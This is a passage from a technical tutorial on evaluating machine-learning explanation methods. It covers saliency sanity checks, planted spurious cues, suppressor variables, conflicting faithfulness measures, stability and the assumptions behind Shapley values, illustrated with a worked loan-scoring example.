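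In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images. They give the example of randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanations are the same as those for a network trained on the correct diagnoses, they don't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

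The plain gradient passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network to make a coarse heatmap. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps together. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. After several steps of randomisation, its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions had stopped resembling the original almost immediately. Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient by the difference between the input and a reference image, so the input's shape remains visible even if the gradient is random. The verdict therefore depends on whether the evaluator ignores the signs of the attributions, as Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018.

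Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output, so a viewer could easily mistake the outline of an object for the basis of the model's prediction.

### Problems with the randomisation test

The task itself can make the explanations of a random network and a trained network similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond mostly to the digit, and a trained network should too, so similar heatmaps could both be correct.

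Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of each image. In one, each image paired an object from a first group with an object from a second, and the network had to name the object from the first group. When an image paired an espresso from the first group with a baboon from the second, the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient covered both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld give example heatmaps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate the methods.

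The measure of similarity causes another problem. A common choice is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. One of its factors is:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method would therefore get an excellent score if it ignored the model and produced new random noise every time. Gradients in deep networks often look like noise, which gives gradient methods an unearned advantage.

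Randomising from the output layer downwards also leaves much of the network intact at first. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay dominant. A unit might receive two equally large groups of inputs, with every input in the first group at least ten times as strong as any in the second. If the unit's weights are random and the first group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the second group contributes more.

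Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the network's outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should therefore also have stayed much the same.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods on a removal test that replaced the highest-ranked parts of an image with blurred copies. But Hooker and colleagues found it no better than random removal once they retrained the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check for whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

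### Revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, averages the explanations for many slightly noisy copies of the input (they recommend 50) before comparing them, and randomises from the input layer upwards. The averaging made gradient methods look worse, as expected if noise had been helping them. The largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

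Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two heatmaps directly. It checks whether the explanation becomes more disordered when all the weights are random:

score = [ξ(explanation after) − ξ(explanation before)] / ξ(explanation before)

To calculate ξ, the evaluator sorts the attributions into bins by size, finds the share p of attributions in each bin, and sums −p log p over the bins. A positive score is good. A method that returns the same explanation for every model scores zero, and one that always returns random noise should score about zero, which removes the advantage noise has under SSIM.

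However, ξ does not depend on which feature has which attribution. When the lender swapped the weights in the loan model, the attribution changed from (0.40, 0.40, 0.15) to (0.075, 0.075, 0.80). Both have two equal numbers and one different one, so ξ is the same and the score is zero, although the explanation changed exactly as it should have. The measure relies on the assumption that a random network will produce a more disordered heatmap, which is more reasonable for thousands of pixels than for three features.

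Researchers still use the original step-by-step test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to a set of attribution methods but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adapts randomisation to text classifiers, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts it to models that locate objects in pictures. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) uses randomisation to test explanations that point to similar training examples, by checking whether the ranking of the examples changes.

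### Planting a cue for the explanation to find

Randomisation can show that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it is correct. To check that, the evaluator needs to know which features the model uses. One option is to generate artificial data in which only certain features matter. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar did this in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) and found that attribution methods often credited irrelevant features even in simple settings.

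Another option is to add a spurious cue to real data, a feature that predicts the label in the training set but has no meaningful connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examine whether explanations would reveal such a cue to someone unaware of it. They imagine an engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, who doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

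They used hand X-rays labelled by age group, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. In each collection they gave one class a cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty.

A model trained on such images won't necessarily learn the cue. Suppose the lender stamps a branch code on every refused application and trains a new model. The model could learn the code, but it could also go on using income and debt, in which case an explanation that left out the code would be correct. Adebayo and colleagues therefore checked each model before testing any explanations. They took images without the cue that the model had placed in other classes, added the cue, and counted:

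spurious score = share of these images that the model now places in the cue's class

They called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods, using SSIM. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

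| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods could find the tag when the model relied on it and the image contained it (first row). But they also highlighted the tag when the model didn't rely on it (third row), with false-alarm scores between 0.73 and 0.81 in the dog photographs. Guided Backpropagation had the highest score in both rows for all three collections. This fits the earlier evidence that it behaves like an edge detector, since a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses it.

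The second row represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations would not alert this engineer. Their measurements alone don't establish this, because the gradient maps from the two models were only weakly similar. But an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and wouldn't know from a difference between two maps to look for a hospital tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from spurious and normal models, argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Even if the explanations contain enough information to tell the two kinds of model apart, a person with only one model might not be able to use that information.

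A model's dependence on the blurred background was harder to detect. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed it, even when the evaluators knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. When they tested the cues themselves as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that the model relied on a cue. They also tested a third kind of explanation, which ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the model relied on a cue, more of the top-ranked images contained it, but to notice this a user would have to start from an image with the cue and recognise what the top-ranked images had in common.

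Finally, they ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
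|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. The explanations may have made people more cautious, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3, but people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model. Explanations are therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag should generate explanations for images that contain the tag and look at the attributions for the class it might predict.

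In a more recent example of a planted answer, Rawal and colleagues used deceptive credit and criminal justice models in 2025. The evaluators knew that each model relied on sex or race.

### When a model uses a feature that predicts nothing

Even with a complete formula for the model, people can disagree about the right explanation. Suppose that repayment depends only on an applicant's savings, which the lender can't observe directly. It can observe two other amounts:

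x1 = account balance = savings + money held for other people

x2 = money held for other people

The model computes x1 − x2, which equals the applicant's savings. More generally, x1 is a signal plus noise, x2 is the noise, and the model subtracts x2 from x1 to recover the signal. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable.

Suppose that the amount people hold for others is unrelated to their savings, and that both amounts vary equally across applicants. Then x1 alone accounts for half of the variation in savings, x2 alone accounts for none, and the two together account for all of it. The model needs x2 to make perfect predictions, even though x2 by itself is no help in predicting who will repay.

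Suppose an applicant has a balance of £5,000, of which £2,000 belongs to a friend. The score is 3,000. With a reference input of zero for both features, the Shapley attribution is +5,000 for x1 and −2,000 for x2. A removal test also shows that x2 matters, because setting it to zero raises the score from 3,000 to 5,000. But the applicant might wrongly conclude that holding the friend's money counted against them. If they gave the money back, x1 and x2 would both fall by £2,000 and the score would still be 3,000.

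An attribution that includes x2 is true to the model, because the model's output depends on x2, but it isn't true to the data if readers take it to mean that x2 is related to repayment. Stefan Haufe and colleagues have argued that attribution methods should give suppressors such as x2 no importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested various methods on artificial data and found that the methods could not reject suppressors as unimportant. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues studied popular methods on a simple problem with two features and correlated noise, and proved that most of them give the suppressor some importance.

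They worry about how people will act on explanations. A doctor might read a highlighted feature as a sign of disease when the model uses it only to clean up another measurement. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a high attribution for a protected attribute, such as sex, doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses it to predict the outcome. The model may be using it to remove sex-related variation from another feature. The paper also argues that a method that can't tell suppressors from features associated with the outcome can't answer questions about causes.

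The opposing view, which fits Rawal and colleagues' evaluation principles, is that an explanation should describe the model. Suppose another lender ignores x2 and uses half of x1 as its score. Both models score the same applicants, but only the first will go wrong if a software fault sets x2 to zero for everyone. An engineer looking for that fault needs an explanation that mentions x2, and so does an auditor checking whether changing a protected attribute would change a decision.

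Oddly, Rawal and colleagues' own test, AXE, would penalise an explanation that ranked x2 first, because x2 alone doesn't predict the model's output. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data raised the same issue, since the 12 "uninformative" features helped a linear model cancel noise, which makes them suppressors. Calling a ranking wrong for putting them first judged it by the data, and may have been unfair to it as an explanation of that model.

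An attribution of zero for x2 would be unfaithful to the model. Haufe and colleagues are right that readers will often misunderstand the faithful attribution, so the evaluator can separately report whether each feature is associated with the outcome in the data. Choosing a value function for Shapley values also involves choosing between explaining the model and explaining the data.

### From a planted answer to a real model

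A high spurious score shows that adding the cue usually changes the model's output, but the model may also use other features. Adebayo and colleagues' ideal heatmap for a spurious model marks only the tag, so if the model also uses the bones, a faithful heatmap would lose points for showing them. An evaluator can check for this by removing the tag from tagged images. If the model still classifies most of them correctly, it has learned something besides the tag, and the ideal heatmap needs to include it.

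The reference attributions used to score explanations can also be too crude. Evaluators often take the coefficients of a linear model as the correct attribution for every input and then check only the signs and order of the features. Rawal and colleagues point out that this gives a perfect score to an explanation that ranks the first feature above the second, with both positive, whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, even though the second feature matters far more in the latter case. For images, evaluators sometimes give an explanation credit for highlighting the "correct" object without checking that the model used it.

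A method that passes on a small artificial model may fail on a large one, where features interact in ways nobody planted. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments covered only image classifiers. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text in 2021 and found that the success of an attribution method depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. Before relying on a method for a particular lending model, an evaluator should therefore plant cues in that lender's data, including some as subtle as the blurred background, and retrain the same type of model.

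## Choosing among tests that disagree

Different tests of the same explanations often give conflicting results. In the loan model, the Shapley attribution (0.40, 0.40, 0.15) did better than (0, 0, 0.15) on five of the eight faithfulness measures and worse on the other three. A lender could make either attribution look good by leaving out the unfavourable scores.

### How far the measures agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, gave an early warning about this. They borrowed the idea of reliability from psychological testing, where a reliable test gives consistent results. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, but a test has to be reliable to measure the right one. They checked three kinds of consistency:

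- inter-rater reliability: whether a measure ranks explanation methods in the same order on every image, as if each image were an examiner marking the same candidates
- inter-method reliability: whether the images that get high scores with one explanation method also get high scores with the others
- internal consistency: whether different measures give similar scores to the same heatmaps

For inter-rater reliability they used Krippendorff's alpha:

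α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones.

Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on one image classifier with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They scored the heatmaps with deletion curves, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, and with the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone. The scores varied widely between images, depended on details of how they were calculated, and could be statistically unreliable for individual heatmaps. The researchers concluded that the measures did not capture the same notion of faithfulness. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*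 (2024) later adapted two of their reliability checks to test other measures.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, made a larger comparison with models that classify documents, label the words on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. They scored 13 explanation methods on 17 measures, nine of them for faithfulness, using four models and eight datasets. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of faithfulness measures:

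| Faithfulness measure | Agreement with the others |
|---|---|
| Average drop, area between deletion curves, faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency | strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-n | moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | weak, with faithfulness estimate only |
| Infidelity, monotonicity | none |

The two measures in the last row had visible faults. Monotonicity is 1 if the output moves steadily in one direction as the evaluator changes features in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. A single small reversal gives a 0, and most of the scores were 0. Infidelity scores, computed in a version that adds random noise to the input, were almost identical for every method except the two based on attention, which is the weight a model gives to each word or image patch.

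The strong correlations are encouraging, but they don't contradict Tomsett and colleagues, who looked at single heatmaps. Saifullah and colleagues compared rankings of explanation methods over whole datasets, where much of the noise in individual scores averages out. A loan officer reading one refusal letter depends on the explanation in it, so knowing that the method does well on average is of limited help.

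Saifullah and colleagues also found that faithfulness correlation gave very similar rankings whether they removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features at a time. In the loan model, the ranking reversed between removing one fault and removing two. But even 20% of a document's features is a large number, so we can't infer from their result what would happen if features were removed singly.

### What each test takes an explanation to claim

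Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement by breaking every measure down into three choices:

1. which comparisons to make, meaning which altered inputs the evaluator runs through the model
2. what counts as a favourable response from the model, such as a large fall in the score
3. how to combine the results into one number, usually by averaging them

Changing any one of these can reverse a ranking. Infidelity, the mean error over all seven ways of removing faults from the loan application, favours the Shapley attribution over (0, 0, 0.15). If the evaluator takes the median instead, the Shapley attribution gets 0.16 and (0, 0, 0.15) gets a perfect 0. The ranking reverses because (0, 0, 0.15) is exactly right for five of the removals and badly wrong for two, while the Shapley attribution is exactly right for three and moderately wrong for four. The evaluator has to decide whether rare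 large errors matter more than frequent smaller ones.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight common measures in terms of these choices and sorted them into three families. Correspondence measures, such as infidelity and faithfulness correlation, test whether the attributions predict or follow changes in the score. Dependence measures, such as comprehensiveness, deletion curves and PGI, test whether changing the features named by the explanation moves the score. Measures of retained support, such as sufficiency and insertion curves, test whether those features are enough to keep the score high. This family also includes PGU, which tests whether changing the other features makes little difference.

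The families correspond to different claims. Take the applicant with all three faults, and compare "low income" with "short history" as the reason for the refusal:

| Family | Claim about the fault | Low income | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Removing it lowers the score by its Shapley value | false: predicted fall 0.40, actual fall 0 | true: predicted fall 0.15, actual fall 0.15 |
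| Dependence | Removing it lowers the score | false: the score stays at 1.00 | true: the score falls to 0.85 |
| Retained support | It is enough for a refusal by itself | true: the score is 0.85 | false: the score is 0.20 |

"Short history" wins in the first two rows and "low income" in the third. These results don't contradict each other, because saying that an applicant was refused "because of low income" may mean any of these things. An applicant who wants to know whether earning more would help needs the claim about dependence, while an auditor checking whether the lender had sufficient grounds for the refusal needs the claim about retained support.

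### Faulty instruments or different claims

Measures may disagree because they measure the same quantity unreliably or because they reliably measure different quantities.

If tests disagree because they are faulty, improving them should bring their results closer together. This happened when Rong and colleagues filled removed pixels more naturally and the rankings from their two orders of removal began to agree. Other signs of a faulty test are large differences between repeated runs and an inability to tell good explanations from random ones. Monotonicity in DocXEval is a clear case, since it gave a score of 0 most of the time and could hardly tell the 13 explanation methods apart.

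If the measures test different claims, they should disagree even when measurement is perfect. They do in the loan model, where we know the score for every possible input and no sampling error or strange input can explain the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues' proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another doesn't depend on measurement error either. They therefore treat faithfulness as an incomplete requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model to meet it, but the requirement doesn't specify what the explanation is claiming.

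Their argument concerns the definitions of the measures, so it can't establish how often measures disagree in practice because they test different claims. DocXEval suggests that this may happen less often than we would expect from the loan model. The five measures that agreed strongly include at least one from each family. Average drop tests dependence, sufficiency tests retained support, and faithfulness correlation tests correspondence.

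Different claims can still lead to the same ranking when features don't substitute for one another. They lead to different rankings in the original model because of its "or". Suppose instead that the lender's score added 0.40 for low income, 0.40 for high debt and 0.15 for short history. Removing any set of faults would lower the score by exactly the sum of their attributions, and no other attribution could do better than (0.40, 0.40, 0.15) on any of the eight measures.

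The strongly correlated measures in DocXEval may also agree partly because they all replaced features with the same values. Infidelity added noise instead. Occlusion, the explanation method that did best overall, also replaces features with those values, which may explain some of its success on the faithfulness tests.

Other researchers have tested the measures directly. One approach, which Shanklin and colleagues attribute to Chan, Kong and Liang, is to count how often a measure rates a faithful explanation above a random one. The F-Fidelity experiments used a similar test on explanations with more and more random errors. Shanklin and colleagues also cite Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who found some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

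Such work can rule out a bad measure, but one that passes may still test the wrong claim. Even a perfectly calculated sufficiency score for the loan model would mislead an applicant who took "low income" to mean that a pay rise would help. An evaluator needs to check that a measure is reliable and that it suits the use of the explanation.

### Stability

Evaluators often test stability along with faithfulness, because an explanation that changes for no good reason is hard to trust. Pereira and colleagues measured stability under small input changes in two ways:

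average sensitivity = average of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over altered inputs x′ close to x

maximum sensitivity = largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over the same inputs

φ(x) is the list of attributions for the original input, and the double bars stand for the size of the difference between two lists. Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each input and computed a new explanation for each. Lower values are better on both measures. The maximum can reveal one large jump that the average would hide.

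A stable explanation can be false. If a lender gives "short credit history" as the reason for every refusal, its explanation is perfectly stable, even if credit history never changes a decision. An edge detector's output is also perfectly stable across models, because it depends only on the image.

An unstable explanation can also be true. Suppose an applicant with all three faults earns one more pound, which moves their income from "low" to "adequate". The score stays at 1.00, but the Shapley attribution changes from (0.40, 0.40, 0.15) to (0, 0.80, 0.15). This change is correct because high debt is now the only fault that adds the 0.80.

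LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, can also give different attributions when rerun with a new random seed, because they run the model on a random sample of altered inputs. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations to sample from. Saifullah and colleagues used 200 samples for documents that could have hundreds or thousands of features, and thought this made reliable estimates of Shapley values infeasible.

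More samples make the results more repeatable, but they don't fix an explanation that has the wrong form. The simplified LIME from the first section used all eight rows of the loan table, so it would produce the same explanation on every run, but its linear formula is still off by 0.20 on every score.

Evaluators can also compare explanations across equally accurate models. Researchers call the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect. Suppose that low income and high debt nearly always occur together. One model could predict default from income alone and another from debt alone, with almost the same accuracy. Faithful explanations of the two models should then differ. That difference is a reason not to rely on one model to learn what makes borrowers default, but it isn't a fault in an explanation of why a particular model refused an applicant.

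### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

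The data scientists cared most about which features came at the top of the list, followed by whether each feature pushed the prediction up or down and by the order of the top features. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. The simplest is:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

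Rank agreement counts only features that have the same position in both lists. Other measures compare signs or the relative order of features that the user selects.

With k = 2 and ties going to income first, the Shapley list for the loan example is income, debt, and the list from (0, 0, 0.15) is history, income. The lists share one feature out of two, so feature agreement is 0.5, but no feature has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0. The feature agreement of 0.5 is below the average of 0.67 for two lists of two features drawn at random from three. Agreement scores therefore need a comparison with chance, especially when k is close to the number of features.

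Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed with each other across types of data and model. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

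DocXEval, a recent paper, shows how much can depend on that choice. Saifullah and colleagues used the three methods that had done best across their criteria to explain how a model classified scanned documents. Raw attention indicated that the model relied mostly on the page image, which supplied up to 80% of the most important features, while Integrated Gradients indicated that it relied mostly on the text. An engineer deciding whether the model needs the page image would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two methods they used.

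Taking a vote among methods would not solve this. Sarpong and Commey point out that Kernel SHAP, exact Shapley values and certain weighted linear regressions compute the same quantity, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. They trace disagreement between methods to five choices:

- the value function, which says what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input
- the path from the reference input to the real one, for methods such as Integrated Gradients
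- the distribution of altered inputs, which defines the "neighbourhood" for methods such as LIME
- the rule for passing importance back through a network

They conclude that every attribution method makes some of these choices, so an attribution has a definite meaning only when they are known.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, examined disagreement between methods and between models together. Metamorphic testing is a way of checking software when nobody knows the correct output: the tester checks whether the outputs for related inputs fit together as they should. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict ratings of red wine. They kept the models whose average squared error was within 15% of the best, 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They explained each model with SHAP and LIME, changed features by a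 fixed amount, and counted how often five expectations failed:

| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
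| Features with almost no importance can change without affecting the prediction or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations were informative, since the rank correlation between attributions and actual effects ranged from 0.29 to 0.71, compared with about zero for random attributions. The failures in the last row mean that a feature with twice the attribution often didn't have about twice the effect. But some of these failures come from testing SHAP as a predictor of the effect of changing one feature. Shapley values aren't meant to predict that, because they average over many combinations of features.

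The third row is more troubling. When SHAP ranked different features first for two models, the models' behaviour usually didn't confirm the difference. LIME seldom ranked different features first, and for wine it gave nearly all 27 models the same top feature on every input tested. One feature may really dominate, or LIME's linear fit may smooth away differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct, so LIME's consistency isn't yet evidence that its explanations are right.

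### A procedure for choosing tests

An evaluator should first write down the claim that people will take from the explanation. "Income mattered" is too vague to test, but "The model would have refused this applicant for low income even if the application had no other faults" specifies the comparison and the outcome. The evaluator should also specify whether the claim concerns one applicant or the method's average performance, since a measure can be reliable for one and not the other.

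The evaluator should next choose tests that match the claim. A claim that certain features are enough needs a test of retained support, and a claim that the output would change without them needs a test of dependence. If people will use the attributions as numbers, the evaluator should test correspondence. If features might substitute for one another, the evaluator has to change them together as well as separately. Shanklin and colleagues examine these choices for American credit-denial notices and find that the setting justifies some of them but doesn't settle others.

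Every test should include a random explanation as a control. For the applicant with all three faults, a fault picked at random averages 0.37 on sufficiency and 0.05 on comprehensiveness. "Low income" does better than random on sufficiency, at 0.15, but worse on comprehensiveness, at 0. Without the control, an evaluator might think a comprehensiveness of 0.05 was meaningful.

Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should fix settings such as the reference input, the number of features to remove, the size of any random changes, the number of samples and the averaging method. Saifullah and colleagues chose replacement values without looking at explanations. They replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features with each candidate value and kept the candidate that reduced the model's performance least, reasoning that any extra reduction probably came from unfamiliar inputs. This approach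 is less suitable for replacements estimated from the other features, which could do well by restoring the information the evaluator meant to remove.

Toolkits make it easier to run several tests. Quantus had the widest range in Pereira and colleagues' comparison, with nine faithfulness measures, four stability measures and two randomisation tests, and it accepts attributions from any method. PGI and PGU come from OpenXAI, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2022. OpenXAI's full version of PGI varies the number of features, k, and takes the area under the resulting curve, so the result doesn't depend on a single k. An evaluator who accepts a toolkit's default settings should be able to say why they suit the claim.

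Finally, the evaluator should report every result, including the tests on which the explanation did badly and the variation across inputs and random seeds. Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 to help researchers report the assumptions behind their attributions. Shanklin and colleagues also recommend reporting and justifying the choices behind the faithfulness measure. A lender that gives low income as sufficient grounds for a refusal would report both the explanation's good sufficiency score and its comprehensiveness of 0, so the applicant would learn that a higher income alone would not have lowered the model's score.

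## What Shapley values assume and how to check them

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. SHAP applies the idea to a model, with the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. Its users often justify it with a theorem that no other division has the same set of reasonable properties. The theorem is correct, but it takes as given what every subset of the members would earn alone. A machine learning model doesn't come with an output for every subset of its features, so someone has to define those outputs.

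### From a game to an attribution

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that each subset S of the players would earn without the rest. In the loan model, the players are the three features. Let v(S) be the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference applicant's values. The value of v is 0.05 for the empty set and 1.00 for all three features.

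A feature's marginal contribution is the amount it adds to the score when it joins the features already present. This depends on what is already there. Low income adds 0.80 if it joins before high debt, and nothing if it joins afterwards. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order in which the features could join:

| Order of joining | Income adds | Debt adds | History adds |
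|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, history | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |
| income, history, debt | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |
| debt, income, history | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| debt, history, income | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| history, income, debt | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |
| history, debt, income | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

These averages, which sum to 0.95, are the attribution used in the earlier sections. With n features there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), but many of them put the same features ahead of feature i, so the usual formula groups them:

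φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

|S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. For income and S = {debt}, it is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, because only the order "debt, income, history" fits.

### The properties that single it out

Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the earnings has all four of these properties:

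- efficiency: the shares add up to the total
- symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares
- dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing
- additivity: if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with a simple game whose value is 1 if every member of some team is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy property implies that players outside the team get nothing, and symmetry and efficiency imply that the members split the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this, so additivity determines each player's share.

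The loan model shows how this works. Write [income] for 1 if income is in S and 0 if it isn't, and so on. The part of the score above the reference is:

v(S) − 0.05 = 0.80 [income] + 0.80 [debt] − 0.80 [income and debt] + 0.15 [history]

Income gets 0.80 from its own term and −0.40 from its half of the −0.80 term it shares with debt, for a total of 0.40. Debt also gets 0.40, and history gets 0.15.

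The equal split of the shared term comes from the symmetry property and is not evidence of how the program works. The Shapley values are 0.40 and 0.40 even for the version of the loan program that never looks up this applicant's debt.

The properties also apply only after someone has chosen v. Suppose the reference applicant has adequate income and a long history but high debt, and so scores 0.85. Low income then adds nothing in any order, debt adds nothing because it is the same for both applicants, and history adds 0.15. The Shapley attribution is therefore (0, 0, 0.15), which the faithfulness tests compared with (0.40, 0.40, 0.15). The theorem applies equally to both, each for its own reference. A lender that used the largest Shapley values to choose the reasons in its refusal notices could change those reasons by changing the reference.

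### Three ways to leave a feature out

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several ways in which researchers had turned a model into a game. They concluded that the results differ so much that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless as a justification. That is a little strong, since the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing a given game, but it can't help anyone choose the game. Three value functions matter most. Write f for the model, x for the input and r for a reference input:

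single reference: v(S) = f(features in S from x, the rest from r)

marginal: v(S) = the average of f(features in S from x, the rest from r) over many inputs r drawn from the data

conditional: v(S) = the average of f over those inputs in the data that have the same values as x for the features in S

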